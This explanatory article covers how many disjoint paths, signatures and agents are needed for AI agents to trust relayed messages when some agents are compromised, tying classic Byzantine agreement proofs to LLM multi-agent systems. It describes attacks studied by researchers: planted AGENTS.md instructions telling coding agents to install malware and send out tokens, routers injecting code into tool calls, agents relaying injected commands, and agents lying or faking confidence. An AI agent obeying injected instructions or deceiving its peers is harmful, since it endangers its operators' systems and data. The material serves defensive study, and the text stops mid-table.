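# Connectivity requirements for authenticated messages among AI agents that may be compromised

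## Messages, keys and paths between agents

A connectivity requirement is the minimum number of separate routes that must join two parties in a network before one can rely on messages from the other, given that some of the parties in between may lie or keep silent. Computer scientists derived the first such requirements in the early 1980s for processors that had to work together although some of them were faulty. In theory, the same requirements apply to AI agents that pass messages through other agents. The number of routes needed depends on whether the messages carry digital signatures.

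Here, an agent is a program that sends, relays and acts on messages, usually running on a language model. Chu (2026), in *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents*, defines an agent more fully as a system built on a foundation language model that takes input from its environment, keeps state over several turns, carries out plans, and changes its surroundings by calling tools or writing to peer agents. A compromised agent may deviate from its task in any way, alone or in coordination with others; older literature calls such an agent Byzantine. The largest number of compromised agents that a design assumes is written f. The definition of a compromised agent covers misbehavior from any cause, but the causes matter when choosing a value for f.

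### How an agent comes to be compromised

A language model receives both its orders and its data as text, so an attacker who can place text where an agent will read it may be able to give the agent orders. Security researchers call this prompt injection. *Agents of Chaos* (Truong-Le, Bennoui and colleagues, 2026), a review of 98 sources on attacks against agents, lists web pages, emails, documents, tool outputs and stored memories among the places where such text can sit, possibly for a long time before it has any effect. According to TechRadar's *AI agents tricked by a rogue downloads file into running dangerous malware*, the security firm Forever Security found a live case in the Downloads folder of a customer's machine. The file was named AGENTS.md, and coding agents treat files with that name as standing instructions. It looked like engineering notes but contained instructions to install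 malware and send out session tokens. Security vendors have an interest in alarming findings, but the firm also reproduced the attack on both OpenAI's Codex and Claude Code.

An agent whose key has leaked must count towards f even if its own software works correctly, because someone else can send messages in its name. Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, left its main database open in early 2026, and the security company Wiz found 1.5 million API tokens in it. Wiz's *Hacking Moltbook* explains that anyone could use these tokens to post and send messages as any agent on the platform. An API token is a kind of password, which a server accepts from whoever presents it, rather than a signing key. A stolen signing key has the same effect on a wider scale, because every receiver that knows the matching public key will take the thief for the agent.

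The operator may also be dishonest from the start. Many agents reach language models through a router, a commercial go-between that forwards requests to several model providers. Liu, Shou and colleagues (2026) examined 28 paid and 400 free routers in *Your Agent Is Mine*. One paid and eight free routers inserted malicious code into tool calls, the commands that the agent's machine then runs, according to Help Net Security's *Command integrity breaks in the LLM routing layer*. Some servers that offer tools to agents over the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for such connections, are malicious too. Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Find a New AI Attack Path* reports that, of the MCP servers the vendor Ox Security flagged as suspicious in 2026, 82% were malicious in the first version it observed. If the figure holds up, most of the flagged servers were malicious from the start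 rather than taken over later by an intruder.

### What a compromised relay can do

A compromised agent between a sender and a receiver can forge or suppress messages. Forgery means getting a receiver to accept a message or key as coming from an agent that did not issue it. The compromised agent can do this by inventing a message or by changing a genuine one on the way. Suppression means dropping a message so that it never reaches the receiver.

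When an agent reaches a model provider through a router, its encrypted connection ends at the router, which opens a second one to the provider. The whole exchange is therefore in plain text inside the router, and the agent cannot distinguish the provider's exact response from a substitute, as *The Proxy Knows Too Much* (2026) points out. Encrypting each hop does not help when the attacker is at the point where two hops meet. *Where Is the Cost of Third-Party API Routers in Agentic Software Development?* (2026) contrasts this attack with prompt injection, in which the attacker influences the model's decision. Here the model may have decided well, but the router replaces the decision afterwards.

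When agents act as relays, the two problems combine. An agent that receives an injected instruction can pass it on as an ordinary task, and the next agent may carry out a command that it would have refused from a stranger. The researcher Syed Anas Mohiuddin demonstrated this on systems connected with Google, JPMorgan Chase and others, according to a report on the Russian technology site iXBT, *ИИ-агенты могут передавать друг другу вредоносные команды через MCP* (2026). He calls it protocol pivoting; Markus Vervier of the security firm X41 D-Sec thinks it is essentially prompt injection. *The Dark Side of LLMs* (2025) describes an earlier laboratory test in which every model ran a malicious command when a peer agent asked for it. Those models date from mid-2025 or earlier, so the 100% rate can't be used to estimate the rate for current ones, though Mohiuddin's cases suggest that the weakness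 persists. Published evidence on this step is still limited. Of the 98 sources that Truong-Le and colleagues kept, only four were mainly about attacks between agents.

*Red-Teaming LLM Multi-Agent Systems via Communication Attacks* (He, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment that varied which agents could write to each other. The researchers intercepted everything sent to one agent in a small group and replaced it with their own instructions. In one test, the goal was to make the group shift the letter of its answer to multiple-choice biology questions. The attack succeeded 93.1% of the time when three agents stood in a chain, on the AutoGen framework, and 43.9% of the time when all three could write to each other and a judge read the whole discussion. Extra routes therefore seem to help. But they did not help on a set of programming problems where the goal was to slip an extra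 function into the code. There the attack succeeded 95.2% of the time in the chain and 96.3% in the fully connected group. The researchers guess that this is because an added function contradicts nothing the other agents wrote, whereas a wrong answer does. The agents ran on GPT-4o, now an old model, so the percentages are out of date, but it probably still holds that a second route helps only if something at the receiving end compares what the routes deliver.

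### Signatures and certificates

A digital signature lets a receiver check by itself who signed a message and whether it was altered. The signer has two matching keys, a secret one that it keeps and a public one that it gives out. It computes a short string, the signature, from the message and the secret key. Anyone with the public key can check that the signature fits the message, and nobody without the secret key can feasibly produce one that fits. If a relay changes even one character of the message, the check fails. A signature does not stop the relay from dropping the message.

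Language-model agents tend to summarise and rephrase messages. In the experiments of *MESA* (2026), which planted false content on one link at a time, the agents further along could ignore, transform or amplify it. A signature covers an exact sequence of characters, so the signature on a message is not valid for a summary of it. A relay therefore has to forward the original unchanged or sign the summary as its own statement.

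According to *On Understanding, Identifying, and Mitigating Vulnerabilities in Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), messages between agents typically carry no cryptographic authentication, and agents often identify each other by conversational context and role descriptions, which an attacker can imitate.

A valid signature proves only which key signed a message, not whose key it is or who controlled it at the time. Nor does it prove that the content is honest, since an agent following injected instructions signs its output with its own genuine key. *Agentic Architecture of Information Systems. The AAM/5C Model* (2026) describes such a case, the "co-signing insider", in which a legitimate key holder signs a malicious policy and the component that enforces policies cannot tell it from a legitimate one. The paper proposes an organisational remedy, which is to divide the keys among several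 holders and require more than one of them to approve.

A certificate is a statement, signed by one agent or authority, that a given public key belongs to a given identity. A receiver that already knows the certifier's public key can check the signature and then use the key named in the certificate. It can repeat this with a certificate signed under the new key, and so follow a chain of certificates, each relying on one certifier's word, to the key of an agent it has never dealt with.

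The chain needs a first key that reached the receiver by some other means, such as an operator installing it by hand. *Distributed authentication for randomly compromised networks* (2008) stresses that an attacker who gets a false starting certificate onto a user's machine can subvert everything that user later communicates. People accept this risk because the alternative scales badly. Giving every pair among 1,000 agents its own secret would require 499,500 secrets, whereas with central certifiers the number of keys that must be handed over safely grows only in proportion to the number of agents.

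### The communication graph and the trust graph

Links and certificates form two different networks over the same agents. In the communication graph, the vertices (points) are the agents and the edges (lines) are the links over which they can send messages. *Don't Trust Stubborn Neighbors* (2026) describes networks of language-model agents this way. In the trust graph, the edges are certificates, each directed from the certifier to the identity certified. *Minimum Certificate Dispersal with Tree Structures* (2011) calls the same construction a certificate graph. A message path is a route from sender to receiver in the communication graph. A trust path is a chain of certificates from a key the receiver already knows to the key it wants to verify.

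In the example used throughout, agent A must reach agent B. They have no direct link, but each is linked to P, Q and R, which are not linked to one another. The message paths are therefore A–P–B, A–Q–B and A–R–B.

Suppose the same engineer installed P and R, copied R's public key into P by hand, and had P sign a certificate for it. The trust graph gains an edge from P to R, although P and R cannot exchange messages directly. Conversely, Q may relay A's messages even if neither has certified the other's key.

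An agent can mistake several message paths for several independent certifications of a key. If A knows P's public key, and P is the only agent that has certified a key for B, A can fetch the certificate over all three message paths and get matching copies. Every copy repeats the same statement by P, so if P lied in it, Q and R will deliver the false certificate unaltered.

### Disjoint paths and Menger's theorem

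Two paths are vertex-disjoint if they share no agent except their two ends. The three message paths from A to B, which run through P, Q and R respectively, are vertex-disjoint, so A can still reach B if any one or two of these agents are removed. Removing all three cuts A off from B.

Three routes are not enough for this if they share an intermediate agent. Suppose that P, Q and R were linked to another agent, S, instead of to B, and that only S was linked to B. There would still be three routes, one through each of P, Q and R, but all would pass through S. The largest set of vertex-disjoint paths would therefore contain only one path, and removing S would cut A off from B.

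In both versions, the smallest cut is as large as the largest set of disjoint paths, three in one version and one in the other. Karl Menger proved in 1927 that for any two agents without a direct link, the smallest number of other agents whose removal separates them equals the largest number of vertex-disjoint paths between them. If there are k disjoint paths, a cut must include at least one agent from each, and no agent lies on two of them, so the cut needs at least k agents. The converse, which is harder to prove, is that if no set of fewer than k agents separates the two, then k disjoint paths exist. The theorem also holds for graphs with directed edges, so it covers trust paths as well as message paths.

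The vertex connectivity of a graph is the smallest number of agents whose removal disconnects it. It describes the worst-connected pair, so it may be lower than the connectivity between a particular pair. In the example with P, Q and R, the vertex connectivity is two, because removing A and B leaves P, Q and R with no links. However, there are three disjoint paths between A and B.

Removal is a good model of an agent that suppresses every message, but not of one that forges messages, because B then receives messages over every path and has to work out which to believe.

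### Delivery, key establishment and agreement

The literature attaches path counts to several tasks, and a count for one is not automatically a count for another.

Delivery requires that when agent A sends a message to agent B, B accepts that message and nothing that A did not send. *Reliable Communication in Hybrid Authentication and Trust Models* (2024) sets up the problem this way for a network in which up to f nodes may be faulty. The task assumes that A and B are honest. Delivery succeeds even if A's message is nonsense, as long as B receives it unchanged.

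In key establishment, A wants to learn which public key belongs to B. Whether A can tell depends on who has vouched for the key and along which chains. Once A has the right key, it can check any number of messages from B, but if it has the wrong one, it will accept the impostor's messages as B's at every later check. A signature scheme for message delivery assumes that agents already have the right keys.

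Agreement requires all honest agents in a group to settle on the same value, even if the agent that proposed it is compromised. Suppose A tells P that the payment is 100 and tells Q that it is 200, with a valid signature on each message. Both messages arrive and both keys are correct, but P and Q hold different values until they compare what A sent them. A group can also agree on a wrong value. In the attacks that *Don't Trust Stubborn Neighbors* examines, malicious agents send their own messages to their neighbours, without tampering with links or rewriting any agent's instructions. They succeed if most of the group adopts their opinion.

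## 1980 to 1986: Unsigned messages need 2f+1 paths

The path count for unsigned messages came from work on agreement. Pease, Shostak and Lamport (1980), in *Reaching Agreement in the Presence of Faults*, studied computers whose redundant processors may have to synchronise their clocks or agree on one reading from a sensor that each reads slightly differently. Exchanging values and averaging them works as long as every processor reports the same value to everyone. A faulty processor may report different values to different processors, and their averages then differ. Three processors cannot tolerate a faulty one among them, although people in the field generally assumed they could before this paper was published.

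Lamport, Shostak and Pease (1982) retold the result in *The Byzantine Generals Problem* as a story about generals besieging a city, some of them traitors. The story gave Byzantine faults their name. The generals first exchange oral messages, whose contents the sender fully controls. A relay can therefore claim to have received any message. Ordinary unsigned messages between AI agents are oral in this sense.

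### Three agents, one of them compromised

In an example with three agents, A, P and Q, each agent is linked to the other two, and at most one is compromised. A announces a payment of either 100 or 200, and P and Q may then tell each other what they heard. Every honest recipient must settle on the same amount, and if A is honest, it must be the amount A sent.

Suppose Q is compromised. A sends 100 to both P and Q, and Q tells P that A said 200. Since A is honest, P has to settle on 100 despite Q's report.

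Now suppose A is compromised instead, and sends 100 to P and 200 to Q. Q truthfully tells P that A sent 200. P has received 100 from A and a report of 200 from Q, exactly as it did when Q was lying. P can't tell who is at fault, so it has to settle on 100 again.

Q has the same difficulty. If A honestly sends 200 to both and P falsely reports receiving 100, Q must settle on 200. Q receives the same messages when A is the compromised one, so it again settles on 200. In that case P and Q hold different amounts, even though both are honest.

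More rounds of questions don't help, because the compromised agent can keep its story consistent through all of them. Pease and colleagues proved this formally for an unlimited number of rounds by specifying every message in the three cases. Lamport and colleagues warn readers to be very suspicious of the informal argument, because they had seen equally plausible "proofs" of false results.

Requiring only approximate agreement doesn't help either. Lamport and colleagues consider generals who need only attack within ten minutes of one another. If three generals could do this with one traitor among them, the commander could send 1:00 to mean "attack" and 2:00 to mean "retreat", and the lieutenants could use their approximate times to agree exactly on the order. Lamport and colleagues have just shown that such exact agreement is impossible for three generals with one traitor.

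### From three agents to 3f+1

Larger groups have the same problem if a third or more of their members may be compromised. Suppose a protocol let six agents agree although two of them were compromised. Three computers could run it by simulating two agents each. If one computer were compromised, only its two simulated agents would be, which the protocol tolerates, so the two honest computers could adopt the decision their simulated agents reached. But three computers cannot reach agreement when one of them is compromised, so no such protocol exists. The same argument works for any f, with each computer simulating at most f agents. A group of n agents can therefore agree using unsigned messages only if n is at least 3f+1.

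Four agents are enough for f = 1. In Pease and colleagues' procedure, A sends its value to P, Q and R, and each of them passes what it received to the other two. Each recipient then holds three reports and takes the majority, or a fixed default if all three differ. If A is honest and sends 100 but R is compromised, P receives 100 from A, 100 from Q and something arbitrary from R, so it settles on 100. If A is compromised, P, Q and R are all honest and report truthfully to each other. They therefore hold the same three reports and reach the same result, whatever A sent.

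With more compromised agents, a liar can also give different agents different reports of what A said. The agents therefore treat every report as a new announcement and run the procedure again on it, leaving out the original sender. This takes f+1 rounds, and the number of messages grows fast. In the version by Lamport and colleagues, agreeing on a single value takes 9 messages among four agents, 156 among seven and 3,609 among ten.

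### Three paths are enough for one compromised relay

So far, every agent could write directly to every other. *The Byzantine Generals Problem* also gives an algorithm for some networks with missing links, the "3f-regular" graphs, in which each agent has a suitably spread set of 3f neighbours. That condition is sufficient but stricter than necessary. The computer scientist Danny Dolev proved the exact condition in *The Byzantine generals strike again* (1982). Agreement is possible if and only if the compromised agents number less than a third of all agents and less than half the network's vertex connectivity. Tolerating f compromised agents therefore requires a connectivity of at least 2f+1.

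Before agents can reach agreement over a network with missing links, they must be able to get a single message across it. Take the network from the opening section, where A reaches B only through P, Q or R, and suppose one of the three is compromised. A sends 100 over all three paths. If P changes its copy to 200, B receives 200 once and 100 twice, and accepts 100. If P sends nothing, B still receives 100 twice. If A has sent nothing and P invents a message, B receives one copy and ignores it.

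Dolev (1981), in *Unanimity in an Unknown and Unreliable Environment*, proved the general version. A sends a copy of its message over each of 2f+1 vertex-disjoint paths, and B accepts a value once f+1 copies contain it. Each compromised agent is on at most one path, so at most f copies can be false or missing. At least f+1 copies therefore arrive unchanged, so B accepts the true message and never receives enough false copies to accept a different one.

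A compromised relay might try to get around this by producing extra copies that seem to have come over other paths. Dolev's protocol therefore attaches the route to each message, and an honest relay adds the name of the neighbour that handed it the message. If relays added their own names instead, a compromised relay could leave its name out. Suppose P sends the relay after Q a false copy labelled as coming from Q. That relay adds P's name, and B discards the copy because P doesn't belong on that route.

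### Two paths are not

Without R, A can reach B only through P and Q. If A sends 100 and P is compromised, B may receive 200 from P and 100 from Q. If A sends 200 and Q is compromised, B may receive the same two copies. No rule for interpreting them can be right in both cases. Asking A to repeat the message doesn't help, because the request and the reply also have to pass through P or Q.

With f+1 disjoint paths, B can at least tell that something is wrong. One of the paths has no compromised agents, so the same forged message cannot arrive over all of them. If B accepted a message only when all the copies matched, nobody could make it accept a forgery, but any single compromised relay could stop it from accepting anything. B needs another f paths, 2f+1 in total, to receive the message despite the compromised relays.

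The general proof takes a cut of 2f agents that separates A from B and divides it into two groups of f, U and W. If A sends 100 and U is compromised, the agents in U can behave as though A had sent 200. If A sends 200 and W is compromised, the agents in W can behave as though A had sent 100. In both cases, B receives messages consistent with 200 from U and with 100 from W, so it cannot tell which value A sent. The same attack works on a smaller cut, with smaller groups.

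This argument has a gap if the protocol is a long exchange in which B sends questions back and U and W send each other messages over their own links, because it isn't obvious that the two stories stay consistent throughout. *Easy impossibility proofs for distributed consensus problems* (Fischer, Lynch and Merritt, 1986) gives a method that closes this gap. The paper applies it to agreement, clock synchronisation and some related problems, but it works just as well for delivering one message.

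We take two complete copies of the network, with every agent in both honestly running its program. In copy 1, A wants to send 100, and in copy 2, A wants to send 200. We swap the links between U and A's side of the cut, so that U in copy 1 is attached to A's side in copy 2, and U in copy 2 to A's side in copy 1. All other links stay the same. Each agent still has one neighbour for every neighbour it expects, so none can notice the swap. We then start the protocol and look at B in copy 1.

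This B is attached to W in copy 1, which is attached to the A that sends 100. These agents see exactly what they would see in the real network if A sent 100 and U was compromised, so B must accept 100. But the same B is also attached to U in copy 1, which is attached to the A that sends 200. These agents see what they would see in the real network if A sent 200 and W was compromised, so B must accept 200. B can't accept both in the same run, so no protocol, however long, delivers messages reliably across a cut of 2f agents.

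The proof makes two assumptions, which *Easy impossibility proofs* states as axioms. Under the Locality axiom, an honest agent's behaviour depends only on its program and what it receives. Under the Fault axiom, a compromised agent can behave in any way toward each neighbour. Signatures would break the Fault axiom, because U could not forge A's signature on a 200 that A never sent. Delivery would still be unreliable if agents could toss coins, because B would accept 100 with some probability and 200 with at most the remaining probability, so it would fail at least half the time in one of the two real situations.

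Dolev split the cut in the same way to prove the bound for agreement. He also remarked that in the smallest case, with one agent in each half, it wouldn't help to tell everybody that the compromised agent is one of those two. An investigation that narrows the suspects to the relays in a cut therefore doesn't remove the need for another path.

### Numbers for small f, and why delivery differs from agreement

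| f | Disjoint paths needed to deliver one message (2f+1) | Matching copies B waits for (f+1) | Agents needed for agreement (3f+1) | Vertex connectivity needed for agreement (2f+1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 2 | 4 | 3 |
| 2 | 5 | 3 | 7 | 5 |
| 3 | 7 | 4 | 10 | 7 |

The 3f+1 bound applies to agreement, not to delivering a single message from A to B. In the triangle of A, P and Q, every message arrives safely because each pair has its own link, but agreement still fails. With f = 3, seven relays between A and B make a network of nine agents. A can deliver a message to B, but the nine can't reach agreement because that takes ten.

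A group can also have enough agents but too few paths. When f = 1, agreement needs at least four agents. The network of A, P, Q, R and B has five, but its vertex connectivity is only two, and a compromised A or B can confuse P and Q. Adding links from P to Q and from Q to R would raise the vertex connectivity to three. The five could then agree by sending each message between unlinked agents over three disjoint paths and otherwise proceeding as if everyone could write directly to everyone else.

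An operator who only wants one agent's orders to reach another intact therefore needs to count only the disjoint paths between those two agents. A group that shares a ledger or a plan needs the stronger condition to hold for every pair of agents.

### What the counts assume

Dolev assumes that every agent can tell which neighbour a message came from. Processors joined by wires meet this assumption almost automatically. Agents don't meet it if they write into a shared channel and recognise one another by a name at the top of the text, because one compromised agent can write all three copies under different names. Each link needs its own authenticated connection. Any router that handles the plain text counts as an agent on the path, so two paths that share a router are not disjoint.

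Agreement also requires an upper limit on the delay that honest relays cause, because it proceeds in rounds and an agent has to know when to stop waiting for a message and treat it as missing. Dolev points out that delivery alone does not require this limit. Every honest copy only has to arrive eventually, since B can wait until it has f+1 matching copies. Without a limit, however, B can never conclude from silence that A has sent nothing.

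B must know f to decide how many matching copies to wait for, but nobody can determine f by inspecting the network. If the operator sets f to 1 and P and Q are both compromised, they can deliver two copies of a false 200 against one true 100, and B will accept the forgery without detecting a problem. Setting f higher is safer but requires two more disjoint paths for each additional compromised agent. Dolev's proof for delivery also assumes that B knows the planned routes beforehand, though he drops this assumption in the same paper.

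The assumption that honest relays pass messages on unaltered may be the most awkward one for language-model agents. B counts matching copies. If P and Q each paraphrase A's message, B has to judge whether two different texts mean the same thing, and a compromised relay can try to write a version that B will accept. An agent that paraphrases therefore has to count towards f, even if it is honest.

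### Experiments that seem to break the bound

Zheng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Reliability of Multi-agent System*, report that groups of seven language-model agents kept giving right answers when six of the seven were "malicious". Under the 1980 bound, seven agents can reach agreement only if at most two are compromised. The researchers claim that language-model agents often exceed this bound because they are sceptical of wrong messages.

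The experiment tried several network layouts, including a chain, a tree, a star and a complete graph, in which every agent can write to every other. The agents answered ten school-level mathematics problems from GSM8K and ten questions from XSTest, which tests a model's judgement of what is safe to answer. With six malicious agents in the complete graph, the group got nine mathematics problems and eight safety questions right. It got only two safety questions right in a chain, and only one in a star with a malicious agent at its centre.

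The malicious agents in this experiment were weaker models, not attackers. They ran on GPT-3.5-turbo, while the honest agent ran on GPT-4o-mini, and the prompts that Zheng and colleagues list contain a request to solve the problem but no instruction to deceive. The researchers chose questions that strong models tend to get right and weak ones wrong. Even so, in the complete graph, 44 of the 70 individual answers to the mathematics problems (62.86%) were right before the agents had exchanged anything. The honest agent gave only ten of the 70 answers, so at least 34 of the right ones came from agents counted as malicious.

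A second experiment is harder to explain away. Zheng and colleagues built a voting method that weights each answer by the agent's confidence. In one version, they read that confidence from the model's internal activations with a small classifier trained to tell right answers from wrong ones. Only one in seven of the initial answers was right, as expected if the honest agent was right and the other six were wrong. The group still reached the right answer to all ten questions of both kinds, in every layout. However, the method needs a truthful reading from inside every agent, including the compromised ones, and an agent that may deviate in any way could send a false reading.

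None of this contradicts the impossibility proofs. They establish a worst-case bound: for any protocol, some behaviour by the compromised agents defeats it. The protocol may still work against other behaviour, such as honest attempts by a weaker model. The task differs too. An agent may be able to solve a mathematics problem alone, but B can't work out alone whether A ordered a payment of 100 or 200, since both are sensible amounts. Zheng and colleagues also measure the share of right answers, either averaged over all seven agents or for the group, whereas agreement requires all honest agents to hold the same value every time.

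Lee, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Multi-Agent LLMs under Byzantine Faults*, attacked the confidence method with false confidence reports. In most of their tests, one of seven agents sent answers from a weak model and claimed a confidence of 1.0 for them. The other six were honest, four using a strong model and two a weak one. On 30 commonsense questions, with GPT-5 as the strong model and every agent linked to every other, the agents' average accuracy fell from 69.0% before the exchange to 14.3% after it. This one liar did more damage than the six "malicious" agents in the earlier experiment. The bound allows for two liars among seven agents, so the method failed even though agreement was still possible.

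In the alternative that Lee and colleagues propose, each agent scores its neighbours' answers itself, discards up to f of those that score below its own, and revises its answer using the rest. On the same commonsense questions, average accuracy stayed at 69.5%. In a harder test on competition mathematics, four agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol faced three attackers. The four agents' accuracy fell from 100% to 10% under the confidence method and to 93% under the new one. Three attackers among seven agents is again more than the 1980 bound permits, but the four honest agents had solved every problem before exchanging messages, so they only had to keep their original answers.

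The method requires the communication graph to be (f+1)-robust, meaning that of any two separate groups of agents, at least one must contain an agent with f+1 or more neighbours outside its group. Here f limits how many compromised neighbours an honest agent may have, rather than how many compromised agents the whole network may have. Under this condition, filtering doesn't disconnect the network, and every answer an agent keeps scores at least as high, in its own judgement, as the lowest-scoring answer from a reliable agent. This guarantee is much weaker than agreement, and its value depends on how well the agent judges answers. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that an overconfident agent may throw out correct answers, and that they tested only one kind of attack, on groups of seven and nine agents.

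In *Can AI Agents Agree?*, Berdoz, Rugli and Wattenhofer (2026) gave each honest agent a random number between 0 and 50 and asked the group to agree on one of those numbers. No number was better than another, so the agents had no correct answer to check proposals against. Every agent could message every other agent, and a run ended when two thirds of the agents voted to stop or after 50 rounds. The agents ran on two fairly small models, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-14B.

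Even with no compromised agents, only 41.6% of 600 runs ended in valid agreement. The larger model reached it in 67.4% of runs and the smaller one in 15.8%. Groups of four agreed in 46.6% of runs and groups of sixteen in 33.3%. The larger model succeeded in 75.4% of runs when the prompt didn't mention possible malicious agents and in 59.1% when it did, although none were present. When Berdoz and colleagues added between one and four compromised agents to eight honest ones, agreement became even rarer. Groups that failed mostly ran out of time and seldom settled on a wrong number.

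These attackers were weaker than the ones in the proofs, because they had to send the same message to everyone and could not forge identities or suppress messages. With one, two or three of them added to the eight honest agents, the group also met the 3f+1 bound, so the 1982 algorithm would have produced agreement in every run. The agents instead negotiated in prose, with a model deciding each round what to propose and whether to stop. The success rates of two small models are limited evidence about current ones, but larger models negotiating this way would still have no guarantee from the bound, because the part of the theorem that guarantees agreement covers only agents that follow the protocol exactly. This is a reason for operators to handle the relaying, counting and voting in ordinary code and let the language model supply only the input value.

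## 1982 to 1988: Signatures reduce the number to f+1

If A can reach B only through P and Q, and one of the two is compromised, B cannot tell a forged unsigned message from the genuine one. If A signs its messages and B already has A's correct public key, B can discard any copy a relay has altered. Lamport and colleagues assume that every agent can check an honest agent's signature, so B can also forward the message to another agent as proof of what A said.

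### One path for origin, f+1 for arrival

B needs only one path to establish that A issued a message, because a copy with A's valid signature is enough evidence even if every relay on its route is compromised.

Compromised relays can still suppress the message. If A sends a signed copy through each of P and Q, and at most one of them is compromised, at least one copy will arrive. In general, f+1 vertex-disjoint paths guarantee arrival, because each compromised agent is on at most one of them, so at least one path has only honest relays. If there are only f such paths or fewer, then by Menger's theorem some set of at most f agents separates A from B, and if all of them are compromised they can drop every copy. The requirement is therefore exactly f+1 paths, compared with 2f+1 for unsigned messages. In the network with P, Q and R, the three paths now tolerate two compromised relays instead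 of one.

B no longer needs to count copies, so it doesn't need to know f. Even if the operator has set f too low, the worst that P, Q and R can do together is leave B with no message. Lamport and colleagues point out that with signatures, B also doesn't need to know which neighbour handed it a message, so agents can safely use a shared channel or a router that sees the plain text. A router that drops messages still counts towards f.

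A relay can deliver a genuine message twice. If A signed an order to pay 100 last week, a relay P can keep a copy and send it again today with a valid signature. Lamport and colleagues recommend adding a sequence number to each message before signing it. *Byzantine Agreement with Authentication* (Gong, Lincoln and Rushby, 1995) shows that this takes some care. If agents sign the time instead, one with a wrong clock may sign messages dated in the future, and a compromised agent can store these until the date arrives. Counters have a similar weakness. Random numbers chosen by the receiver avoid it but require an extra round of messages. An agent that takes part in two procedures at once must also mark which one each message belongs to. A message can end up in the wrong procedure even without an attacker, for example when a hardware fault makes a processor read from the wrong buffer.

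### Agreement with signed messages

Signatures also let three agents agree when one of them is compromised, which is impossible with unsigned messages. Suppose A sends P a signed amount of 100 and Q a signed amount of 200. P and Q forward these messages to each other, so both hold two amounts with A's signature. Since only A could have signed both, P and Q know that A is compromised and fall back on the same default, such as paying nothing. If A is honest and Q is compromised, Q can't forge A's signature on 200, so P sees only 100 with A's signature and accepts it.

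The algorithm by Lamport and colleagues extends this to any number of agents. A signs an amount and sends it to everyone. When an agent receives a properly signed amount that it hasn't seen before, it records the amount, adds its own signature and sends the message to every agent that hasn't signed it yet. At the end, each agent accepts the amount it recorded if there is exactly one, and otherwise applies a fixed rule that is the same for everyone.

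This takes f+1 rounds, one for A's announcement and f for relaying. For example, suppose there are four agents, A, P, Q and R, and that A and P are compromised. In the first round, A sends a signed 100 to Q and R, and a signed 200 to P. In the second, P sends the 200 to Q but not to R. If the procedure stopped there, Q would have recorded both amounts and R only 100. In the third round, Q forwards the 200 to R, so both have recorded both amounts.

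P might wait until the third round to send the 200 to Q, so that Q has no time to forward it. The algorithm prevents this by requiring more signatures in later rounds, and a message that arrives in the third round must carry three different ones. Only two agents are compromised, so at least one of the three signers is honest, and that agent already sent the amount to everyone when it first saw it. The same argument works for any f, because f+1 signatures always include an honest one.

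If A is compromised, it can sign dozens of different amounts and make the honest agents forward them all. In *Polynomial Algorithms for Multiple Processor Agreement* (1982), Dolev and Strong had each agent forward only the first two amounts it sees, since two are enough to show that A is compromised. Ten agents then send at most 153 messages, compared with 3,609 in the unsigned procedure with f = 3. The total grows with the square of the number of agents. In the 1983 journal version, Dolev and Strong reduced the total to the order of n times f, still in f+1 rounds.

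They also proved that no procedure works in fewer rounds, whatever the messages contain. An example with three agents shows why one round isn't enough for f = 1. If A sends 100 to both P and Q, both settle on 100. Now suppose A sends 100 to P but 200 to Q. P receives the same message as before, so it settles on 100, and Q must do the same to agree with it. Finally, suppose A sends 200 to both. Q receives the same message as in the second case, so it again settles on 100, even though A sent only 200 and may be honest. For larger f, the proof also changes one message at a time, and uses the other compromised agents to hide each change from at least one honest agent. The proof needs at least f+2 agents, which is also the smallest group that always has two honest agents who could disagree.

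The agents usually have to wait for all f+1 rounds even if nobody misbehaves. Borcherding explains in *Partially Authenticated Algorithms for Byzantine Agreement* that an agent that has seen two signed amounts can settle on the default immediately, but one that has seen only one can't be sure that a second won't arrive in the last round.

### Agreement when some links are missing

With signed messages, agents can still reach agreement when some of them have no direct link, provided a path of honest agents connects every pair of honest agents. Lamport and colleagues call this the weakest possible condition, because if two honest agents can communicate only through compromised ones, one may never learn what the other has received. A vertex connectivity of at least f+1 guarantees this condition, since removing any f agents then leaves the rest connected, whereas unsigned messages require a connectivity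 of 2f+1.

The number of rounds rises to f+d, where d is the largest number of links a message must cross to get from one honest agent to another through honest agents. The network of A, P, Q, R and B has a vertex connectivity of two, so with f = 1 the five can agree using signed messages but not unsigned ones. Whichever agent is compromised, any two honest agents are at most two links apart, so agreement takes three rounds. Suppose A is compromised, and it signs 100 for P, signs 200 for Q and sends nothing to R. In the second round, P and Q forward their amounts to B. In the third, B sends 200 to P, 100 to Q and both amounts to R. All four honest agents have then recorded 100 and 200.

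An operator who can't estimate f can run the procedure for n−1 rounds, where n is the number of agents. Lamport and colleagues prove that this works for any number of compromised agents, as long as the honest ones remain connected.

### Unpredictable delays bring back 3f+1

All these agreement procedures depend on deadlines. Decentralized Thoughts (2019), a blog on distributed computing, restates Dolev and Strong's theorem and lists synchrony (agents working in step, with known limits on delay) as a requirement, along with keys that everyone knows. Messages sent over the open internet have no known limit on delay.

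*Consensus in the Presence of Partial Synchrony* (Dwork, Lynch and Stockmeyer, 1988) covers two cases in which timing is only partly predictable. In one, delays have a limit that nobody knows. In the other, the limit is known but holds only after some unknown time. Agreement requires at least 3f+1 agents in both cases, with or without signatures. If delays never have a limit, no deterministic procedure can guarantee agreement, even if the only possible fault is that a single agent stops working.

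Signatures don't help because a slow agent looks the same as a silent one. Suppose P, Q and R each start with an amount and must agree on one. If all honest agents start with the same amount, they must choose it. If P and Q are honest and start with 100 while R is compromised and silent, P and Q must eventually settle on 100 without hearing from R. Likewise, if Q and R start with 200 and P is silent, Q and R must settle on 200.

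Now suppose P and R are honest, P starting with 100 and R with 200, but messages between them are slow. Q is compromised and signs two conflicting statements, telling P that it started with 100 and R that it started with 200. P sees exactly what it would see if R were silent, so it settles on 100. R settles on 200 for the same reason. When P and R hear from each other, Q's two signatures prove that it lied, but by then both have decided. Replacing each agent with a group of f agents extends the argument to 3f agents.

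One more agent is enough to prevent this. In a group of 3f+1, an agent can wait for 2f+1 matching votes, because at least that many agents are honest and will eventually answer. Any two sets of 2f+1 votes share at least f+1 voters. At least one of those voters is honest, and an honest agent doesn't vote for two amounts at once.

| f | Disjoint paths to deliver an unsigned message (2f+1) | Disjoint paths to deliver a signed message (f+1) | Agents for signed agreement, known delay limit (f+2) | Agents for signed agreement, unpredictable delays (3f+1) |
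|---|---|---|---|---|
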